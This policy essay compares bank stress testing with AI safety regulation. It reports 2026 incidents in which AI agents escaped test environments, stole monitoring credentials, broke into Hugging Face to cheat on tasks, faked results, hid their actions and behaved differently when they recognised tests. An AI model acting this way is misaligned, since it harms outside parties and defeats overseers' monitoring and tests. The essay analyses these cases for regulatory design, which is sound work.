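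A real recession may not follow the same timetable. American share prices also fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, but nine months after the peak they were down by only about a fifth. An option bought at the peak would have expired worthless in July 2008, two months before the worst of the crisis, leaving the bank with less capital and no hedge. A replacement would by then have cost far more, because investors no longer thought a crash unlikely.

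Barr sees the practice as a warning of what banks could do if they fully knew the models and scenarios, and he lists other possible methods, such as temporarily making the balance sheet look safer just before the test. But banks bought these hedges while the equations were still secret, because they needed to know only the general shape of the scenario. Secrecy is therefore not a complete defence against gaming. It is also not the only one, since supervisors eventually stopped the practice by dealing with the banks directly.

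The October proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but, as Barr pointed out, did not estimate how much this would reduce capital. The Federal Reserve's forecast that total requirements will barely change therefore assumes that banks will behave as they do now, though the new rules may change that.

### What economic theory says about secrecy

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams study whether a regulator should reveal its model. In their theory, banks that know the model can choose assets that pass the test even though they are too risky, but keeping it secret may lead banks to avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing.

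Gaming makes a model's errors more costly than they look. Suppose a bank has $50bn of each of two kinds of loan, with these losses in a severe recession:

| | Actual loss | Loss in the supervisor's model |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 6% | 6% |
| Second kind | 8% | 3% |
| Bank with half of each | $7.0bn | $4.5bn |
| Bank with only the second kind | $8.0bn | $3.0bn |

The model already underestimates the bank's losses by $2.5bn. If the bank learns the equations and moves entirely into the second kind of loan, its projected loss falls by $1.5bn while its actual loss rises by $1bn. The underestimate doubles to $5bn even though the model is unchanged. A supervisor who checked the model against the bank's old portfolio would find only $2.5bn of that error.

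Secrecy can also make banks too cautious. Suppose a bank could earn $10m on a new kind of loan, but would lose $30m if the hidden model treated the loan harshly. The bank will refuse to make the loan if it thinks the chance of harsh treatment is more than one in four, even if the model would have treated the loan well. The supervisor could reassure the bank by making the whole test easier, but some risky loans would then pass too. Leitner and Williams find that revealing part of the model can therefore be better than complete secrecy, for instance when a shortfall of capital would not do much damage.

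Their theory does not completely support either side. The 2019 disclosures, which gave banks the main variables but not the full equations, were already a compromise of the kind they describe. The fear of failing is also weaker under the present American rules than in a pass-or-fail test, because harsh treatment raises a bank's buffer proportionately. Banks could also learn something about the secret models from their yearly results, which were highly predictable in 2013 and 2014. Publishing the equations therefore has smaller benefits and harms than a move from complete secrecy to complete openness would.

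Publishing stress test results can prevent banks from sharing risk, a separate problem that Itay Goldstein and Leitner examine in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). Suppose ten banks each need to sell an asset for at least $100m to stay in business. The asset is worth $130m at five of them and $90m at the other five, but neither the banks nor investors know which is which. Investors will pay the average of $110m, so all ten survive. If the supervisor publishes each asset's value, the five banks with $90m assets can no longer sell them for $100m, so they fail.

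If the weak assets are worth only $60m, the average is $95m, and no bank can raise enough money if the supervisor discloses nothing. If the supervisor names two of the weak banks, the average for the other eight rises to about $104m, and those eight survive. Some disclosure is therefore useful in bad times, even when full disclosure would do harm.

The Federal Reserve cites later work by Goldstein and Leitner for its claim that publishing more about the tests will help investors judge banks. American law already requires the Fed to publish a summary of the results, so the dispute was mainly about disclosing how the models produce them. Publishing the models could make the results less informative if banks learn to reduce their projected losses without reducing their risk. An investor could use the models' equations to correct for some of this, but would also need detailed data on each bank's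 loans.

### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr's alternative is to set buffers by regulation and use the test only for supervision. He cites *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, a 2024 paper by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo. Supervisors could then keep the models private while still publishing each bank's results.

The difficulty is deciding what should replace the present buffers. If two banks of equal size have buffers of 5.4% and 2.5%, a common buffer of 2.5% would reduce their combined buffers by more than a third. A common buffer of 3.95% would keep the total the same, but it would lower the riskier bank's capital requirement and raise the safer bank's.

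Barr wants to avoid both results. Past tests have suggested that the largest trading banks need more than the 2.5% minimum, so he would add a requirement based on the risks in their trading books. If later tests showed it was too high or too low, he would adjust it through public comment. He admits that requirements would fit individual banks less closely than they do now, even with the power to require more capital from a particular bank in exceptional cases.

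The Bank Policy Institute rejected the idea. Sarah Flowers, its head of capital advocacy, said that Barr would abandon the move towards transparency, and called his approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law and with commitments the Federal Reserve had made to a federal court. The legal objection is easier to make against secret models that set binding requirements than against those used only for supervision. But the industry has reason to worry that the two uses would not stay fully separate. If supervisors used a secret test to justify an individual capital order, the bank would again face a requirement based on a calculation it could not see.

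Separation also carries a risk, because supervisors would have to decide to act on a bad result, and they hesitated for months at Silicon Valley Bank. It would probably give them a better test for finding problems, but it would improve safety only if they acted on the results.

Some critics of the final rules share Barr's preference. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, is now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. He told reporters that the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital and use it instead as a flexible supervisory tool, according to 鲍. The six governors other than Barr chose to keep using the test to set capital. A later Board could still end that use by writing new rules, but banks would know the test's equations until supervisors replaced them, so the test would lose part of the advantage Barr wanted for it.

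## Scenario-based duties for AI developers, in force and proposed

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to consider how their models could cause a disaster. EU law has required this since 2025 and California law since January 2026, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Developers write the scenarios themselves and run most of the tests. No supervisor sets a common scenario for them, the way the Federal Reserve does for banks.

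| | Who writes the scenario | Who runs the test | What counts as failing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's bank test | Supervisor | Supervisor | Capital below the minimum | A larger fall in capital means a higher requirement |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risk above the level the developer has called acceptable | Developer must fix or withhold the model |
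| California and New York | Developer | Developer | Breaking duties to publish and report | Fines of $1m to $3m per violation |
| Developers' own frameworks | Developer | Developer | Reaching a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Developer adds safeguards or restricts the model |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous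 AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Under that chapter, a developer must look for systemic risks of its own accord and always include these four:

- helping people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
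- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The developer then writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise". The definition sets no minimum severity, so two developers could follow the code with very different scenarios.

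The choice of scenario affects how hard the developer has to test the model. If the scenario is a skilled criminal gang using the model to shut down hospital networks, the evaluators must be at least as good as the gang at getting the model to use its full abilities. A weaker test is enough if the scenario involves a lone amateur. In either case, the evaluators must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and they should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations.

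Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

Next, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which is closer to an expected-loss calculation than to a stress test. Banks can base that calculation on long records of defaults, but AI developers have few past disasters to count, so the code accepts a label such as "moderate" in place of a number.

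The developer also sets its own pass mark. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a cyber tier at 50% success on a set of difficult attack tasks, and its model scores 40%. If outsiders with more time have usually achieved scores a fifth higher, the model's true score may be 48%. If improvements after release usually add 5 points, the model will reach 53% and cross the threshold. A developer with a sensible margin would treat the model as having already crossed it. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

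If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has made the model safer and assessed it again. If it finds the risk acceptable, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, before releasing the model. The public sees at most a summary of this report, which gives the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. Listing those conditions resembles a reverse stress test, since the developer has to ask what would prove it wrong.

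The code does set a common severity for one threat, the theft of models. Developers must protect their models from outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1m and no initial access to the company. This is the closest the code comes to a scenario written by a supervisor. Developers decide which other attackers to expect, although a hostile government could spend far more.

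### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For breaches of the Act's transparency rules, the higher of the two applies, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). For a developer with €20bn of turnover, 3% is €600m.

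*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can therefore reject a developer's favourable assessment of its own model, although it has no common pass mark to apply.

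The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. In November the Commission was still gathering information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed as a result.

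Three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The Commission is working on this by building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026) in the German trade publication etailment.

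The AI Office will need enough experts. The code's lead drafters expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people. By comparison, more than 150 people worked on the American test of 19 banks in 2009.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by its result, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

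- a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction
- a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This is more specific than the EU code about how bad an outcome must be, but developers still have to work out how it might happen.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must also disclose how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The bill's digest on CalMatters says the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company. These risks matter because a model can do damage before its release.

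A developer breaks this law by failing to publish its framework, follow the framework it has published, or report serious incidents. Having a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

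New York's RAISE Act is similar. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. As in California, the heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500m of annual revenue. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that these developers must publish frameworks explaining how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

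New York's law differs mainly in who supervises developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rulemaking power inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers will send this office their assessments of the risks from internal use, but IRMI notes that the state's public records law will not apply to those assessments. From 2028 the office will publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The public will therefore be unable to compare developers as investors can compare banks.

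The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones. California's limit is $1m per violation. A $1m fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500m threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20bn in revenue.

Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors can find out whether a developer has done what it promised, which a regulator cannot easily learn from the developer's own summaries. But if auditors check each developer only against its own framework, a developer with lax thresholds can still get a clean report.

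### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies remain responsible for identifying dangers and testing for them, and American law does not require them to keep these promises. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, dismisses the accord as self-regulation. The auditors could still be useful if they publish their findings, because a company that ignored a bad report would at least have to explain itself to investors and customers.

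### Developers' own frameworks

Several developers had frameworks of this kind before any law required them. In these frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and lists the safeguards it will need once a model reaches that threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template that developers can adapt for the EU code. In the template's cyber example, a model reaches the threshold when it can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication by itself.

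In such a framework, the company uses scenarios mainly to set the threshold. Later tests compare a model's measured capabilities with that threshold, usually without a new estimate of how much harm would follow. A bank supervisor, by contrast, recalculates each bank's losses in every test.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having reached Critical for cyber capabilities. It released the model that month, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

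OpenAI therefore set the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and chose how to respond. It made an unwelcome finding about its own product and acted on it, which is some evidence that such frameworks can work. But a company under more commercial pressure could decide differently, and where no law applies, nobody could overrule it.

That month OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A capability threshold lets a developer go ahead unless tests show that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requirement would make the developer stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive.

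### Proposals for stricter American rules

Negotiators in the US Senate have discussed a legal duty for AI developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Under the plan, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of their precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators have also debated letting the government block a model's release, with federal courts involved, and stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", the standard developers would have to meet.

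Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he also wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. He suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

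Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules but finds it practical, at least in principle, to evaluate models before developers use them to build their successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Bank supervisors do both themselves, while under most of the AI rules now in force the developer does both first.

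### Ideas borrowed from financial regulation

Some stress tests involving AI examine financial firms rather than AI developers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. It will examine how financial firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and disrupted services. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In a letter published in August (FSB, 2026), he urged governments to support the safe release of AI models and urged financial firms to improve their ability to recover from attacks.

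Other proposals would apply parts of financial regulation to the developers themselves, mostly supervisory bodies and examiners rather than stress tests or capital requirements.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American securities brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

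This would give developers a common test and pass mark, which neither the EU code nor the state laws provide. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, in which the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would depend less on the industry's money and cooperation, but it would need an act of Congress.

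*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, comes closer to bank supervision. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check these levels against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

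The Common Dreams article calls for licensing, independent evaluation, liability and "financial backstops" for frontier AI. It also argues against relying on money alone, because insurance, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that a company can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is a global catastrophe. It concludes that only rules that apply before the harm occurs, including a legal power to halt development, would work in such cases.

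The argument is strongest for the worst outcomes, because neither capital nor compulsory insurance could compensate for millions of deaths. Either could cover $1bn of property damage, the threshold in California's law, and an insurer that expected to pay for such damage would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

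## Which parts of the bank method carry over to AI developers

Bank supervisors use capital to measure how well a bank comes through the scenario and to absorb the losses, and a bank that falls short can raise more of it. No single quantity does all of this for an AI developer, so a regulator copying the method would need a separate replacement for each use. Several incidents in summer 2026, during tests of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps using software tools), suggest what those replacements would have to do.

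### What went wrong during tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Some agents tried increasingly risky methods when a task seemed impossible, instead of giving up.

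In late May, a team at OpenAI saw signs that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the runs responsible only after another alert on 19 July.

OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and controls. Testing only the public product would therefore have missed most of the danger.

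The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a person reviewing a piece of software rejected an agent's malicious code.

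These figures are not general failure rates, because AISI had set some tasks up wrongly, which led agents to believe they could not solve them within the rules. Some agents also used accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Still, the incidents were not isolated, as Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing.

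### What a pass mark could measure

A capital ratio works as a pass mark for banks because losses on credit cards, mortgages and trading all reduce the same capital. The table shows four possible pass marks for an AI developer.

| Pass mark | What the tester would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Estimated deaths or damage in the scenario | The estimate needs a reliable model of harm |
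| Containment held | Whether an agent gets outside its permitted area | A few hundred runs can miss rare failures |
| Response time | Time from the first forbidden action until somebody stops the agent | A fast agent can do damage first |
| Money to pay claims | Funds and insurance compared with estimated damage | Money does not prevent the harm |

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the American government block an AI model if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1bn of damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. These thresholds would define how severe the harm to be avoided is, but somebody would still have to work out whether a particular AI model could cause it. Bank stress tests use loss models for that step.

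Containment is easier to observe, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. If the pass mark is no escapes, the result may depend mainly on how many runs the tester does. A tester who sees no escapes in 122 independent runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only escape rates above about 2.4%.

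Developers can directly improve their response time, which should be measured from the agent's first forbidden action. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July. At Hugging Face, agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is nearly 300 an hour, so agents could do a lot even if the response were fast by human standards.

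*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a research proposal modelled on the Basel rules, comes closest to a capital ratio. It would track three quantities for models that developers use internally: computing power at risk, hours spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, and a score for how reliably it behaves as intended. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. But hours of testing measure effort, and a developer could spend many without finding the important weakness.

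### Harm that capital cannot absorb

A bank's owners lose money first when its borrowers default. But if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company bears the cost, and the developer's capital falls only if a court or a law makes the developer pay.

If a developer with $20bn of capital is legally liable for $2bn of damage caused by its agent, it can pay the victims in full. If the damage is $100bn, it can pay at most a fifth.

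*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers hold capital in proportion to how misaligned their models are, meaning how far the models pursue aims the developers did not intend. This could make unsafe models more expensive to own and leave money to pay claims. But the proposal depends on measuring misalignment accurately enough to set a capital requirement. Banks' risk weights are at least based on records of how often borrowers have defaulted.

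Spare safeguards are a better counterpart to capital, because they can prevent harm to others. Suppose a developer has three barriers between an agent and the internet, and each fails in 10% of serious attempts. All three fail together in 0.1% of attempts if their failures are independent, but in 10% if the same weakness defeats all of them. As with loans in the Basel formula, the correlation between failures matters more than the average failure rate. Axios reports that the agents at OpenAI obtained credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, so the same intrusion could have weakened more than one safeguard.

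### Data and severity

AI developers have no counterpart to banks' long records of defaults. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these include escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover up what the agent had done. The incidents are useful evidence of what can happen, but estimating their probability would also require knowing how many times agents ran without one. Even then, the records would be of little use for estimating the likelihood of disasters far worse than any of the 44.

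Simulations can fill part of the gap. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could capture a well-defended network.

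A supervisor could use results like these to anchor a scenario, for example by requiring developers to withstand an attacker with the best skills any model has shown in testing. The Federal Reserve's 10% unemployment floor comes from past recessions, and the AI equivalent would be an incident at least as bad as the worst on record. But AI capabilities have kept growing, unlike unemployment, which rises and falls, so the worst past incident may soon be too mild a test.

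The supervisor could allow for growth, but the allowance would be uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, these rates imply growth of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times, or 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

so a scenario built on the earlier estimate would assume less than half as much growth. Two later models then exceeded both trends, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes. They also came close to perfect scores on its longest tasks, which means the tests can no longer measure their limits well.

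Relying on a single scenario would be risky anyway. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) considers one too few even for banks, which have much better data. For AI agents, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which makes reverse stress tests more suitable. A developer could start from an outcome such as a stolen model or an agent running undetected, and ask which combination of failures would allow it. The answers would help it choose safeguards but would be hard to turn into a common requirement.

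### What could replace raising capital

A bank that is $1bn short can raise $1bn from investors. A developer with an unsafe model can add safeguards, limit what the model may do, delay its release or stop training, but it has no equivalent way to add a known amount of safety.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models and tightened its controls. It also now expects staff to pause an activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

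A supervisor could scale its response to the size of the shortfall, as the American capital buffer does. A small shortfall might mean closer monitoring, a larger one a ban on connecting the model to outside systems, and a very large one a halt to its use. Limits on dividends keep money in a bank, but a pause only gives a developer time, so the supervisor would also have to say what must change before the pause ends.

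Pauses can be expensive for developers. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams. It would therefore owe more than $400bn whether or not it was allowed to release a model. A regulator might hesitate to fail a developer if doing so could bankrupt the company.

American bank supervisors could take that risk in 2009 because the Treasury had $700bn from Congress as a backstop. Judge considers the backstop critical to the test's rigour in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft. Public money could keep an AI developer in business during a pause, but it would not make the model safer. A government would also need people and secure computers ready to contain the model, and the legal power to take control of it if the developer could not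 control it.

The test might change little if its results have no set consequence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, makes this objection to a plan under which officials would review new models but might not be able to block them. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* is more favourable to tests that mainly provide information, and gives bank stress testing as an example. However, the results of the American bank test also set each bank's capital buffer.

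### One hypothetical test in five steps

Suppose a supervisor wants to know what would happen if agents went beyond their permitted task during a developer's own tests.

1. Scenario. Each developer runs 300 agents on difficult tasks. About 22% of the tasks have no permitted solution, the same share that OpenAI's models had never solved in the test behind the Hugging Face incident. One safeguard, chosen by the supervisor, has already failed. Everything the agents could reach outside their permitted area is a simulated copy, and staff do not know when the exercise will begin.

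2. Measurement. There is too little data for a loss model, so independent testers observe what happens. They use the developer's internal version of the model and only the monitoring that it normally runs on such work. Two developers get these results:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden action | 3 of 300 | 24 of 300 |
| Average time until the developer stopped the agent | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
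| Longest time | 5 hours | 25 minutes |
| Uncontrolled time, averaged over all 300 runs | 1.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

3. Pass mark. The developer must stop every agent within 30 minutes of its first forbidden action. Developer A fails, although its agents misbehave much less often. On average the two look similar, but in its worst case A leaves an agent uncontrolled for five hours. In 2009 American supervisors used two capital ratios because one could hide a weakness, and the same applies here. If forbidden actions may also occur in no more than 5% of runs, B fails too.

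4. Disclosure. The supervisor publishes these figures for each developer by name, along with the general scenario. It keeps the tasks secret so that it can use similar ones again, and withholds details of any security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

5. Remedy. Developer A must install automatic shutdown, and until it passes a new test it may run agents only on computers with no outside connection. Developer B may keep its present arrangements but cannot give the model more access until it has reduced the rate of forbidden actions. The supervisor announces both consequences before the test.

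OpenAI and AISI would both have failed the exercise in July 2026 if judged by the 30-minute mark. If the testers had examined OpenAI's internal tests as well as its public product, the exercise would also have shown that OpenAI was not running its best monitoring on those tests. But even if 300 independent runs produced no forbidden actions, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 1,000 incidents per 100,000 runs.

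### When a model recognises the test

The results also depend on agents behaving the same way outside the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model never takes forbidden actions when it recognises a test, but takes them in 5% of other runs. If it recognises 80% of test runs, testers will see forbidden actions in only 1% of them. A later version that recognises 98% will have a measured rate of 0.1%, so it will look ten times safer even though it behaves the same in real use.

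Banks can also do well in a test without becoming safer, as some did by hedging against the kind of recession the Federal Reserve usually tests for. The article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* and Tarullo (2024) both raise concerns about how predictable the American bank tests have become. AI developers may be similarly tempted to train a model on tasks like those in a known test.

The comparison fails in other respects. A bank's managers have to decide to buy a hedge, and supervisors can find it on the balance sheet. A model may detect a test without anyone at the developer intending it to, and its behaviour may then change from one run to the next.

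Secrecy is also less useful for testing AI developers than for testing banks. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) suggests that deliberately ambiguous test design can make it harder for firms to prepare for fixed tasks. That may stop a developer from training for a particular test. But a model can detect an unfamiliar test if the setting looks artificial, so the tester has to make it realistic.

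Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave its agents live internet access partly to see what they could really do, and some of them acted against real people. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that one agent first thought the internet might be simulated, then concluded it was probably real and continued anyway. AISI says the evidence on what its agents believed is mixed. A convincing imitation of the internet would be safer than live access, but it would be expensive to build and probably still imperfect.

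Thinking about the test does not always improve a model's behaviour. At OpenAI, many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grading system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. Banks that game a stress test make themselves look safer than they are, but a model that knows it is being tested may look safer or more dangerous than it would in ordinary use, so testers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed margin.

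### Independent testers and comparable results

Supporters of a bank-style test can argue that outsiders should at least measure developers the same way. METR has shown that this is partly possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week period. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge.

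Each developer chose to take part in this pilot and could decline another. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can also limit what outsiders examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings in May and June.

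A legal right of access could solve much of this, as it does for bank supervisors. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, among other things.

Comparable results would let customers and governments see which developers were falling behind, and a remedy fixed in advance would give staff less room to explain away a bad result. But developers might all prepare for the same test and share the same blind spot. The supervisor could vary the tasks each year while keeping the measures the same, though some changes in the results would then reflect the tasks instead of the models.

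### Unknown scenarios, new models and false comfort

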